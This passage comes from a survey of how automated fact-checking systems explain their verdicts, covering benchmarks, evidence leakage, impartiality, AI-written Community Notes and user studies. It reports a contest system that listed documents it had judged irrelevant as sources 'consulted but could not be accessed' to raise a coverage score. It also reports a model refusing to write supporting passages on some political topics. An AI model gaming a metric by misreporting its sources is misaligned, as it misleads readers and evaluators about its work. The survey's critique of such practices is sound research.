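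*VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims that include images or video, used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write corrected versions of about 32,000 false or misleading claims, because fact-checkers rarely publish checks of accurate ones. Automated rescoring rejected 178 of the corrections (0.6%) as still too inaccurate and another 9.9% because the scores disagreed too much. A further test, of whether anyone would plausibly share the corrected claim, rejected 23.1%, for example because they were too specific. It is apparently easier for models to make a claim accurate than to make it sound like something a person would post. However, models also did the checking, so the 0.6% probably understates how many corrections were still too inaccurate.

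For the windmill claim, put simply, a correction might look like this, with the additions in bold:

- **Claim:** A windmill could run until it falls apart without repaying the energy used to build it.
- **Correction:** A windmill **at a poor site** could run until it falls apart without repaying the energy used to build it, **but one at a good site can repay it in three years or less**.

The correction meets all four of CECOR's conditions, with Hughes's original passage as the evidence. It deletes nothing from the claim, which misleads by omission, so a system that highlights or masks false words would find none. Training on inserted errors may not help much either, because those errors are wrong details in otherwise correct claims, whereas this claim lacks a condition. The meme's other error, the attribution to Homer-Dixon, is an ordinary substitution that masking could fix.

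A correction also has to be true, which actionability in Sokol and Flach's original sense does not require. If a developer reworded the windmill claim until the system returned "true", the new wording might still be false.

### The dates of the claim, the evidence and the check

Suppose someone posted in May 2013 that no woman had won the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. The post was true at the time, but the same sentence has been false since August 2014, when Maryam Mirzakhani won the medal.

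| Date | In the example | Why the explanation needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | May 2013 | Fixes which state of affairs the claim describes |
| Evidence | A list of winners, with its publication date and the years it covers | Shows whether the evidence applies to that state of affairs |
| Check | Today | Shows how current the verdict is |

A useful verdict would be "True when posted in May 2013, but false since August 2014, when Maryam Mirzakhani won." If someone reposts the sentence today without its date, readers will take it as a statement about the present, so the checker should treat it as a new claim.

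The publication date of the evidence matters less here than the period it covers. A list of winners published this year is good evidence about 2013 because it gives the year of each award, but a list published in 2010 could not cover 2013.

When a statistic is revised after someone cites it, the claim was reasonable at the time, even though it was never true. An explanation that gives both figures and their dates is fair to the speaker and shows readers that the figure was revised.

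CAAFC searches for evidence from the claim's date and from the present, then puts it in chronological order. Its treatment of one claim shows how newer evidence can mislead. The claim, which the dataset labels true, was that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks did not stop the general public from catching coronavirus. CAAFC's search found a 2021 article explaining that officials had discouraged the public from wearing masks in early 2020 and later reversed their advice. Three language models then classified the claim as false, and the researchers treated the dataset's evidence as outdated. But the later reversal does not change what the Surgeon General had said before it.

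The researchers found 57 claims in AVeriTeC on which all three models contradicted the label, and attributed these conflicts to outdated or incomplete evidence. Three annotators who examined 100 such cases from several datasets generally preferred the newer evidence, so some labels probably need revision. After the researchers removed the 57 claims, CAAFC's accuracy with the dataset's own evidence rose from 78% to 88%. Deleting 57 wrong answers would account for the whole rise, since 390 correct verdicts are 78% of 500 claims and 88% of 443. Switching to the dated search results then raised accuracy to 89.4%, and this smaller gain better indicates what the new evidence contributed.

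### Evidence that gives away the answer

Most datasets of real claims come from published fact-checks, which are usually still online. A system that searches for the claim may find the article, copy its verdict and summarise its reasoning. Researchers call this leakage, because evidence published after the claim reveals the verdict. News stories that quote the fact-check also reveal the verdict.

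Using earlier fact-checks makes sense in a working service, since many false claims recur. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) built politically slanted chatbots that had to include at least one fact-checking source where possible, and reports that this helped them reach correct verdicts. But in a benchmark, using earlier fact-checks makes a system look better at checking new claims than it is. It also gives the system too much credit for its explanation, since the argument may come from a journalist.

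To limit leakage, AVeriTeC is meant to use only evidence from pages published before the claim. This rules out the fact-check itself if the recorded dates are right, but websites often update pages without changing the date, and search engines sometimes guess it. The rule also excludes legitimate evidence. A fact-checker who starts work the day after a speech can telephone the speaker's office or use a record released that morning, but a system under the rule can do neither.

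A date limit on the search does not help if the fact-check was in the model's training data, but testing on newer claims does. FACTors, one of the datasets used to test CAAFC, includes 196 claims that appeared after the release of two of the models tested. VeriTaS is a dynamic benchmark, so claims newer than the models it tests can keep being added. Neither approach helps if the system can search the live web without a date limit. CAAFC's search runs up to the present, so it could return the fact-checks that supplied the labels.

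### Three meanings of impartiality

An explanation can be impartial in its wording, choice of evidence or treatment of political sides. A calm, factual paragraph may rely entirely on sources from one party. A system could also choose evidence fairly for each claim, yet require stronger proof from one party's politicians than from the other's.

People can judge directly whether wording is impartial. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) had participants rate notes on a nine-point scale from "Favouring Democrats" to "Favouring Republicans". At least three supporters of each party rated every note. These ratings measure how impartial a note seems, but raters may not notice evidence the writer left out.

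The evidence a system retrieves can change substantially while its verdicts stay almost the same. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) studied a system that writes an imaginary fact-checking passage and searches for documents that resemble it. Instructing its model, Llama 3.1, to write passages that supported or refuted each claim changed about half of the retrieved documents but shifted the verdicts by 4% at most. An audit of verdicts alone would have detected very little, although explanations built on the two sets of documents could differ greatly. The model also refused to write passages supporting some claims, including claims about Donald Trump and Covid-19, but readily wrote passages against them. Such refusals would bias a system's search toward evidence against those claims.

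One remedy is to require a search for evidence both for and against a claim. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) describes a fact-checking agent whose written rules require it to search for counter-evidence and check its own work before giving a verdict. The agent also ranks sources in four tiers of reliability, and that ranking could be biased. CAAFC's preference for primary sources has the same weakness. Its designers discuss Trump's 2025 claim that the Biden administration had spent millions on making mice transgender. They count CNN as a potentially biased secondary source and WhiteHouse.gov as a primary one, but Trump's own administration ran the White House website by then.

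Researchers can test equal treatment by keeping the claim constant and changing who makes it. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) attached 800 PolitiFact claims to fictional accounts that differed only in the owner's job, such as line cook or company vice-president. None of the seven commercial models they tested in October 2026 was more suspicious of posters with lower-status jobs, and one was slightly more lenient towards them. In a separate comparison of six open model families, training increased suspicion of lower-status posters in two, by less than one percentage point. Both were trained with versions of the same published recipe.

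However, all seven commercial models judged claims more sceptically when the account had two earlier posts rated false. A poor record may be a fair reason for caution when evidence is thin, but an explanation that cites only the evidence would hide the record's influence.

Political comparisons of real posts are harder to interpret. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million fact-checking requests made on X to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Both bots were more likely to rate posts inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts. This could reflect bias or a real difference in accuracy. Earlier research had found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to make the kind of swap that AlDahoul and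 Zaki made, but change the party instead of the job.

Professional verdicts are also an imperfect standard for settling it. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of a sample of 100 posts and Perplexity on 57.7%, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time.

### Ratings of AI-written Community Notes

X's Community Notes programme offers a different measure, which is whether people who usually disagree both accept an explanation. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note to everyone only if it reaches a sufficient helpfulness score. In simplified form, the scoring model predicts a rating as follows:

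rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and fᵤ × fₙ is how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint, which in practice largely follows the left–right divide. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of its support, so iₙ stays low.

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write notes, which volunteers rate in the same way as human notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such program for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. They scored each rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The AI notes scored at least as high as human notes with every group of raters, but their advantage was about 0.10 among neutral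 and left-leaning raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

Raters could also tag notes with reasons. On posts with both kinds of note, they tagged 15.4% of AI notes as argumentative or biased, compared with 22.3% of human notes, and more often praised the AI notes' sources. They tagged similar shares as incorrect, at 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human notes. The AI notes' advantage seems to come from tone and sourcing rather than fewer errors. The AI notes' main weakness was that raters more often considered them unnecessary, in many cases because the program had corrected a joke or an opinion.

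Studies disagree on whether X displays AI notes more often than human ones:

| Study | Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer, same set of posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | 24 AI writers, all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All AI writers, all posts | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Li and Bakker's program could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. The other two studies compare notes on different posts, and AI writers can choose posts where a note is likely to succeed. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) also reports that X displayed 15.8% of political notes written by AI and 5.7% of those written by people.

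A low display rate can simply mean that few people rated the notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studies notes that an AI drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. The revisions made the notes more helpful on average, but only 1.8% of the notes reached the helpful status needed for display. Half of the notes had five raters or fewer, compared with a median of 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes.

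Acceptance is also becoming a less independent measure, because developers now aim for it directly. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes its AI writer, which produced 52% of all the notes rated helpful in June 2026. The team trained one of its writing models on what people had previously found helpful. Other models predict which posts will attract a helpful note, filter out drafts that raters would probably reject and delete notes that receive poor early ratings. A high score shows that such a writer predicts raters' judgments well. Its notes may also be accurate, but the score doesn't establish that.

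Ratings also can't be used to tell which posts a writer ignored. Alexios Mantzarlis, writing for Indicator in May 2026, argued that the topics and languages of AI notes reflect bias in how the programs were set up. If a program checked one party's posts far more often than another's, every note could still win approval from both sides.

### False balance

False balance is journalists' term for giving a true and a false position equal standing in a report, which may lead readers to conclude that the evidence is evenly divided. An explanation of the windmill claim that gave one paragraph to studies of energy returns and another to the meme would be misleading, even though its tone was impartial.

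This is a good reason not to give each side equal space, but it does not justify searching less hard for one side's evidence. A checker can look just as hard for evidence that turbines never generate as much energy as it took to make them, then report how much it found and how good it was. Li and Bakker instructed their program to seek sources from across the political spectrum, and its notes still had to argue that a post was misleading. The notes did well on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where the evidence is often one-sided. The researchers did not test the instruction separately, so it may have had no effect on the ratings. It evidently did not prevent the notes from taking a position.

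The objection is stronger against requiring cross-party approval before publication. R Street Institute explains that X's system can hold back a note with dozens of mostly favourable ratings if the support comes from one side. On a subject where most of one party believes something false, an accurate correction may never appear. The rule protects readers from partisan notes but also withholds some true ones, so a fact-checking organisation that adopted it would let the people who believe a claim block its correction.

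For the windmill claim, it would also be a mistake to exclude the minority position altogether. The explanation should include a clause about poor sites, because evidence supports it, but should leave out the idea that turbines in general run at a loss.

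## How explanations are generated and which requirements they meet

Researchers generate explanations of verdicts in four main ways: summarising a finished fact-check, prompting a language model with evidence that someone has already chosen, searching the web for evidence before writing the explanation, and drafting a full article for publication. These methods differ greatly in how much human work they build on. Software that summarises a published fact-check can use a journalist's whole investigation, while software that searches the web may start with only the claim.

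### Summarising a finished fact-check

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of generating written explanations for verdicts. It used LIAR-PLUS, a dataset of 12,836 statements that PolitiFact had checked. PolitiFact's articles usually end with a short summary of the ruling, which the dataset stores separately. The software received the claim and the rest of the article, and had to produce an explanation with the same content as the summary. The articles averaged 904 words and the summaries 89.

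The software copied sentences instead of writing new ones. For each training article, the researchers found the four sentences that shared the most word pairs with the journalist's summary, then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to select them. They trained a separate model to predict the rating, and a joint model to do both tasks at once. Three people then ranked the explanations of 40 claims from 1 (best) to 3, with ties allowed:

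| Average rank (lower is better) | Journalist's summary | Separate model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of important points | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Non-redundancy | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Overall quality | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.90 |

Joint training improved coverage and overall quality but barely changed redundancy. However, agreement among the raters was low, at 0.18 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

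In another test, pairs of people were asked to judge whether a claim was true or false from the explanation alone. Both chose the correct answer for 40% of the journalists' summaries, 30% of the joint model's explanations and 24% of the separate model's. For a quarter of the separate model's explanations, both said they lacked the information to decide.

One claim was that Gwen Moore was Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress. The separate model's explanation ends with a question copied from the article about whether this was true, but leaves out the answer. The joint model's explanation includes the sentence with the answer, which is that Moore ranked first in missed votes among the state's eight members.

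Copying also loses the argument that connects the facts. A model given only the journalists' short summaries predicted PolitiFact's six ratings better than one given the full articles (0.443 against 0.313, where the maximum is 1). The articles contain more facts, but the summaries explain how the facts bear on the claim.

This method can be used only after people have done most of the work that automated fact-checking is meant to do. In the Moore case, a journalist found the voting records, compared the members of the delegation and chose a rating before the software began. The method could still help an organisation with the much smaller job of writing short versions of its published checks.

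### Prompting a language model with fixed evidence

A language model can instead receive a claim with a set of documents and return a verdict and a paragraph of reasons. Eldifrawi and colleagues point out that when separate models predict the verdict and write the explanation independently, the explanation may contradict the verdict. Predicting the verdict first and giving it to the explaining model avoids this, but if the verdict is wrong, the model may still argue for it.

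Other systems generate the explanation before the verdict. They split the claim into parts, check each part against the evidence and accept the claim only if every part holds. For the claim that the director of *Interstellar* was born in 1960, such a system identifies the director as Christopher Nolan, finds that he was born in 1970 and rejects the claim. The windmill claim, which misleads by omission, would probably pass this check.

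A model may also misquote its documents. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure called a Tribunal that guards against this. Two model roles propose quotations for and against the claim, and ordinary code confirms that each quotation appears in the passage cited. An auditor model then judges what each quotation establishes, without being told which side proposed it. Code derives the verdict from the remaining quotations.

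On 300 claims, a single small model reached the correct verdict 186 times and the Tribunal 153 to 164 times, because the Tribunal left almost half the claims undecided. It was right on 77% to 81% of the claims it did decide. A reader can find every quotation behind those verdicts, but the code confirms only that the quoted words are in the passage, and the auditor can still misread them.

### Comparing models' arguments with experts'

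Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, asked whether models given fixed evidence argue as experts do. They used 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresented a real scientific study. The experts' arguments came from reviews by the fact-checking site Health Feedback. The main comparison had four steps:

1. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B each read the claim and the full study, then returned a verdict and an explanation.
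2. For explanations of the correct verdict, "incorrect", GPT-5 divided the text into arguments. Each argument linked details of the study to one of nine fallacies, such as hasty generalisation. GPT-5 did the same for the experts' reviews.
3. All three models judged whether each argument matched an expert's. A match required the same fallacy and similar content.
4. The researchers checked whether the study supported each unmatched argument. The three models then judged whether it was relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

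| Result | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts without the study | 84.9% | 76.6% | 82.1% |
| Correct verdicts with the full study | 74.6% | 44.6% | 73.4% |
| Arguments examined | 158 | 84 | 127 |
| Arguments that matched an expert's | 19.0% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Arguments accepted, matched or not | 81.7% | 86.9% | 80.3% |

More than three-quarters of each model's accepted arguments differed from the experts', so an explanation can be sound without resembling an expert's. In one case, about hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected only that the claim generalised too hastily from the study. The model generated the same objection and a second one, that the claim left out relevant evidence, which also passed the check.

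All three models gave the correct verdict less often when they were given the study, but the prompts also differed, so the study may not be the whole reason. The verdict figures are weak evidence that the models understood the studies. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%, and the models may also have seen the Health Feedback reviews in training.

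The acceptance figures are also less reliable than they appear. Apart from those that matched an expert's, the automatic check initially found support for only 49.6% of Qwen's arguments. The figure rose to 81.1% after one of the researchers, who knew which model had produced each argument, rechecked the failures. The same three models also judged their own and each other's arguments. The figures cover only explanations of correct verdicts, so Claude's high acceptance rate applies only to the minority of cases in which its verdict was correct.

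Ghafoor and colleagues compare the written arguments of people and models, though they describe their method as comparing reasoning paths. GPT-5 extracts each path from the text of an explanation, so the study is good evidence about the quality of models' arguments but does not test their faithfulness.

### Searching the web before explaining

A system that searches for its own evidence comes closest to doing a fact-checker's job. It turns the claim into queries, retrieves pages, selects passages and passes them to a language model, which returns a verdict and an explanation with links.

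Simple systems have done well in competitions. Ullrich and Drchal's two-step system, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), retrieves text and gives it to a language model. It came first in a contest on real-world claims. Their later system for claims with images, described in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, adds a reverse image search, which looks for other pages where a picture has appeared. It came third in its contest, using one GPT-5.1 call per claim at an average cost of about 1.3 US cents.

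More elaborate procedures do not necessarily produce more correct verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues earlier tested their Tribunal with web pages retrieved for each claim. It used twelve to thirteen times as many model calls as a single model but returned three fewer correct verdicts on each of two sets of a hundred claims.

The search is usually the weak point, because if it misses the decisive document, the model can write a clear, well-cited explanation of the wrong verdict. The search may also find an existing fact-check, in which case the system is in effect summarising again.

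Searching also makes replicability possible because the program can log what it did, whereas a model given ten documents from a dataset has no search to report.

### Drafting a full article

A published fact-check does more than justify a verdict. In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2025) interviewed four experienced fact-checkers, who wanted an article to explain where the claim came from and how it was interpreted, connect the evidence to the verdict, and let readers verify everything from the listed sources. One also wanted it to explain why the claim was worth checking.

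The researchers then built QRAFT, which receives a claim, its verdict and the evidence. It assigns three roles to language models:

1. A planner takes notes on each document and writes an outline.
2. A writer turns the outline into a draft. The planner checks the draft against a list of the fact-checkers' preferences and can revise the outline up to five times.
3. An editor asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages, then lists changes. This can also happen up to five times.

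Generating an article with QRAFT cost about six US cents. QRAFT cited more than 90% of the documents it received, while GPT-4o-mini with a single prompt cited about 30%. Only 1.3% of QRAFT's citations linked to URLs that were not in the supplied evidence.

Fact-checkers were less impressed when they rated articles on twelve climate claims without knowing who or what had written them. On a five-point scale for publishability, QRAFT's articles scored 3.25 and the published articles 4.83. The fact-checkers said that QRAFT presented relevant facts but failed to build arguments from them. One article gave the amount of carbon dioxide emitted by burning fossil fuels but did not connect this to the claim, which was about how much atmospheric carbon dioxide was natural. They also said that a complete draft saved them little time, because they would have to verify every argument in it. QRAFT ran on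 GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may write better articles.

The CheckThat! competition made the same task a public contest in 2026. It scored articles on 1,158 claims using the average of four measures, which Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, define as follows:

- **Entailment** measures how far passages of the article and of the journalist's article imply each other, according to an entailment model.
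- **Citation recall** is the share of cited sentences that their sources support.
- **Citation precision** adds the condition that the sentence needs every source it cites.
- **Evidence coverage** is the share of supplied documents that the article cites at least once.

*UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) reproduces the results for all eleven teams. The table shows four of the teams and the organisers' baseline, a single prompt to GPT-5-mini.

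| Entry | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (1st) | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| Galat and Rizoiu (2nd) | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| DS@GT (3rd) | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| Hasan and colleagues (8th) | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

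The runner-up's program built each article from a template with an opening sentence, a conclusion and one line for each document. Each line consisted of "According to" and the website, followed by a sentence copied from the page. A small language model helped choose which sentence to copy, but no language model wrote any of the prose. When Galat and Rizoiu let larger models write all or part of the article, the score fell. They acknowledge that the template does not produce the fluent prose that fact-checking needs.

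About nine-tenths of the third-placed system's lead over the baseline came from coverage. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, explain that their program set aside documents that were empty or seemed irrelevant, then added a sentence to the article listing them as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed", so that each one counted towards coverage. They describe this as a way to raise the score. It would mislead a reader, because the program had opened some of these documents and judged them irrelevant.

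Hasan and colleagues used a more conventional process of planning, writing, revising and checking each citation with an entailment model. The resulting articles had better citations than the baseline's but a lower entailment score. They conclude that supporting each sentence does not produce an argument from the evidence to the verdict. The fact-checkers said the same about QRAFT. However, the generated articles had 250 to 450 words, while the journalists' averaged 2,105, so a low score may partly reflect what a short article has to leave out.

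### What automatic scores measure

The most common automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words or word sequences that an explanation shares with a human reference text. In its simplest form:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the explanation

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "A windmill at a poor site may never repay its energy." An explanation that replaces "poor" with "good" is wrong but scores 91%, because it shares ten of the reference's eleven words. "Turbines with little wind can run at a loss for their whole lives" makes nearly the same point as the reference but scores 17%, because it shares only "at" and "a".

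In the study by Atanasova and colleagues, people also preferred the joint model's explanations overall, although the separate model had a slightly higher ROUGE score. One claim in the study was that more than half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The journalist's summary, as the dataset recorded it, mostly repeated the claim. The separate model scored well because it repeated the claim too. The joint model scored lower, but it gave the number of cancelled modifications, which a reader needs to judge the claim.

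BERTScore compares words using a language model's representations of their meaning, so it can recognise paraphrases, but it distinguishes poorly between good and bad articles. In the evaluation by Sahnan and colleagues, sentences pasted together from the evidence scored 0.83, while articles that GPT-4o-mini wrote from a single prompt scored 0.79. Neither score measures whether the sources are real, whether the evidence supports the verdict or whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Both also penalise valid arguments that are missing from the reference, and *Beyond Verdicts* suggests that such arguments are common.

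A language model acting as a judge can assess such arguments if its instructions ask it to. Sahnan and colleagues wrote scoring guides with fact-checkers and gave them to Prometheus-2, a model trained for evaluation. The table compares its scores with the fact-checkers' own, out of five:

| Quality | Judge model: single prompt | Judge model: QRAFT | Fact-checkers: single prompt | Fact-checkers: QRAFT | Fact-checkers: published article |
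|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.31 | 4.70 | 4.41 | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.33 | 4.77 | 3.91 | 4.16 | 4.66 |
| Importance | 4.21 | 4.54 | 2.83 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Evidence presentation | 4.11 | 4.56 | 3.62 | 3.45 | 4.79 |

The judge model rated QRAFT clearly better than the single prompt at presenting evidence, whereas the fact-checkers rated it slightly worse. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the judge model scored a large dataset and the fact-checkers scored only twelve other claims. Still, a developer who relied on the judge model would have thought QRAFT had solved the problem of presenting evidence.

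Judge models also tend to favour text written by other language models. More fundamentally, they have access only to what the developer gives them. A judge that reads an explanation and a reference cannot determine whether a link works, whether the search missed a document or what influenced the verdict. It also cannot establish that a reader would understand the explanation.

Human ratings are more informative when they separate kinds of error, because developers need different fixes for invented evidence and faulty inference. *RW-Post* (2026) asked three annotators to rate explanations of 40 social media posts for invalid inferences, misused or invented evidence, and support for the verdict. AgentFact did better than an earlier system, LEMMA, on all three, and the dataset's reference explanations scored nearly perfectly, from 0.94 to 1.00.

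### The four methods compared

The marks below are based on the best evidence for each method, and individual systems may do better or worse. "Partly" means tests found both successes and clear failures. "Untested" means no study discussed so far measured the property for that method.

| Requirement | Summary of a finished check | Fixed evidence | Web search | Full article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
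| Faithfulness | Untested: raters judged only the text | Partly: explanations help predict a model's answers, but models often keep a verdict without the sentences they cited | Untested on fact-checks: in question answering, planted words drew citations away | Does not apply: a person supplies the verdict |
| Support for the verdict | Partly: two readers inferred the correct verdict from 30% | Partly: 61% to 85% of CLUE's explanations implied the model's verdict | Partly: a program sometimes overruled the verdict that the written reasons supported | Partly: fact-checkers found facts without arguments |
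| Coverage of relevant evidence | Partly: ranked below journalists' summaries | Partly: CLUE's explanations left out most of the supplied pairs | Partly: accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when a system had to search full collections | Partly: QRAFT cited over 90% of documents but did not always use them well |
| Parsimony | Partly: short, but more redundant than journalists' summaries | Untested: raters of CLUE's explanations hardly agreed | Partly: raters often found AI-written Community Notes unnecessary | Unmet: fact-checkers found QRAFT's articles repetitive and too detailed |
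| Verifiability | Partly: the original article lists sources, but the summary does not | Partly: code can confirm a quotation but not its meaning | Partly: raters praised AI notes' sources but tagged 24% of notes as incorrect | Partly: 67% of the CheckThat! winner's cited sentences passed the source check |
| Replicability | Unmet: the method involves no search | Unmet: someone else chose the documents | Untested: programs can log searches, but nobody tried to retrace one | Unmet: someone else chose the documents |
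| Uncertainty and gaps | Unmet: the method has no step for them | Partly: CLUE explains conflicts but not missing documents | Partly: some systems report what they searched, while others blame missing evidence wrongly | Untested: Hasan and colleagues asked for caveats but did not score them |
| Correction | Untested | Partly: models write accurate corrections, but mostly by other models' judgement | Partly: CAAFC scored well after rewriting its text to suit the scorer | Untested |
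| Timing | Untested | Untested | Partly: CAAFC sorts evidence by date, but a later policy change misled its models | Untested |
| Impartiality | Untested | Partly: a poster's job hardly affected verdicts, but earlier false posts did | Partly: raters tagged 15% of AI notes as argumentative or biased | Untested |

No method has any requirement marked as met, in part because one clear failure is enough to lower a mark to "partly". The web-search column has no "unmet" marks, but it combines the best results of several systems, and no single system has passed all of these tests. The table omits personalisation because these systems generally have no information about their readers.

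### Gaps in methods and gaps in definitions

Some of these failures come from how a method works. If a method does no search, even a well-written summary cannot describe one, and a program that receives the verdict from a person has no uncertainty estimate of its own to include. Adding a search log or a step that looks for missing evidence would fix such problems. Faithfulness is harder to achieve because the usual pipelines have no step that ties the explanation to whatever produced the verdict.

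Other marks are uncertain because nobody has defined the requirement precisely enough. On importance, the fact-checkers gave the published articles 3.25 out of five for explaining why the claim mattered, below QRAFT's 3.75. But they said some organisations would accept an article without such an explanation, so a low score need not indicate a fault. Redundancy has a similar problem, since raters given the same definition agreed only slightly better than chance.

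Researchers can tell the two kinds of gap apart by giving the same explanation to several people who know the evidence. If they agree that it fails, the method needs work, but if they disagree about what would count as success, a better model will not resolve the disagreement. They would probably disagree about the windmill explanation, because whether it covers everything relevant depends on whether they take the claim to be about all windmills or only some.

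CheckThat!'s coverage measure was defined so loosely that a weak method could score well. CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3* page describes coverage as the proportion of evidence that an article cites correctly, but the scoring program counted any citation in the right format. If it had counted a document only when the citing sentence passed the support check, the list of unread sources would have scored zero. The template system's coverage would have fallen from 0.996 to roughly 0.3, because it cited each document once and passed the check about 30% of the time.

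## Effects of explanations on people's judgements

Automatic scores do not measure whether an explanation makes readers better at judging claims. To measure this, researchers show people a system's answers, some right and some wrong, with different explanations, and record which answers they accept. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance. A low rate of overreliance is a good result only if readers also accept the right answers, because someone who rejected every answer would have a rate of zero.

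### The experiment with the windmill claim

Warren and colleagues recruited 208 members of the public for the experiment that included the windmill claim, using Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone judged the same eight claims. The system's verdict was right for four and wrong for four, and in each set its certainty was above 50% for two claims and below 50% for the other two. For instance, it wrongly labelled "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics" as true with high certainty.

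Each participant saw one type of text throughout: verdict explanations, uncertainty explanations or, in the "no explanation" group, just the verdict and percentage. For each claim, they had five minutes to decide whether to use the system's prediction or do more research.

They used the prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They also used it more often when the system's certainty was high (63%) than when it was low (47%). The type of explanation had no detectable effect on these choices:

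| Measure | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct predictions | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used incorrect predictions | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Usefulness rating, out of 7 | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.70 |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

If "do more research" counts as the right response to a wrong prediction, the three groups chose well at similar rates (68%, 70% and 69%). Yet when asked how much the explanations helped them determine how reliable the system was, both groups with real explanations gave higher ratings than the group without them.

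Participants given explanations opened fewer documents, perhaps because the explanation, alone or with one document, told them enough. Their choices were no worse, so the explanations seem to have saved them effort. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document, and participants said they had based 68% of their decisions on the evidence, compared with 52% on the explanation. Sun adds that people used the system's prediction in 50% of the decisions where they reported relying on evidence and in 64% of the others. People who already doubted a verdict were probably more likely to consult the evidence, so this difference does not show that evidence made them more cautious.

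Some participants compared the explanation with the documents and found mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Others found the uncertainty explanations contradictory. As printed in Sun's thesis, one of the uncertainty explanations misquotes the claim it explains, giving 18% of gun owners instead of 82%.

### What the experiment leaves open

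Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the system's output successfully whichever explanation they saw. This may be right, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without it. Finding no detectable difference between explanations also does not prove that they had the same effect. The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a difference of a few percentage points in overreliance.

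The system ran on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model from 2024, and the researchers lightly edited its explanations for consistent structure and length. A newer model might argue more convincingly for a wrong verdict. The researchers also hid the sources' names and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Several participants complained about this. Some looked for other signs of quality, especially statistics, which made a document seem credible even though they didn't know who had compiled the figures.

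Participants also faced an unusual choice. In early trials, people had to say whether each claim was true or false, and they often read the evidence and ignored the system. The researchers therefore asked participants to choose between using the system's prediction and doing more research. Choosing "do more research" can mean that the verdict seems wrong or only that the participant is unsure. For the windmill claim, the researchers counted "false" as the correct verdict, so a careful participant who took the word "could" literally and asked for more research was recorded as rejecting a correct prediction.

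### Experiments with older models

Earlier experiments had less encouraging results. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, drawn from a set that other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claim. Three others also saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT arguments, one for the claim and one against it. ChatGPT's single explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows the share of claims each group judged correctly, split by whether the single explanation was right or wrong.

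| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
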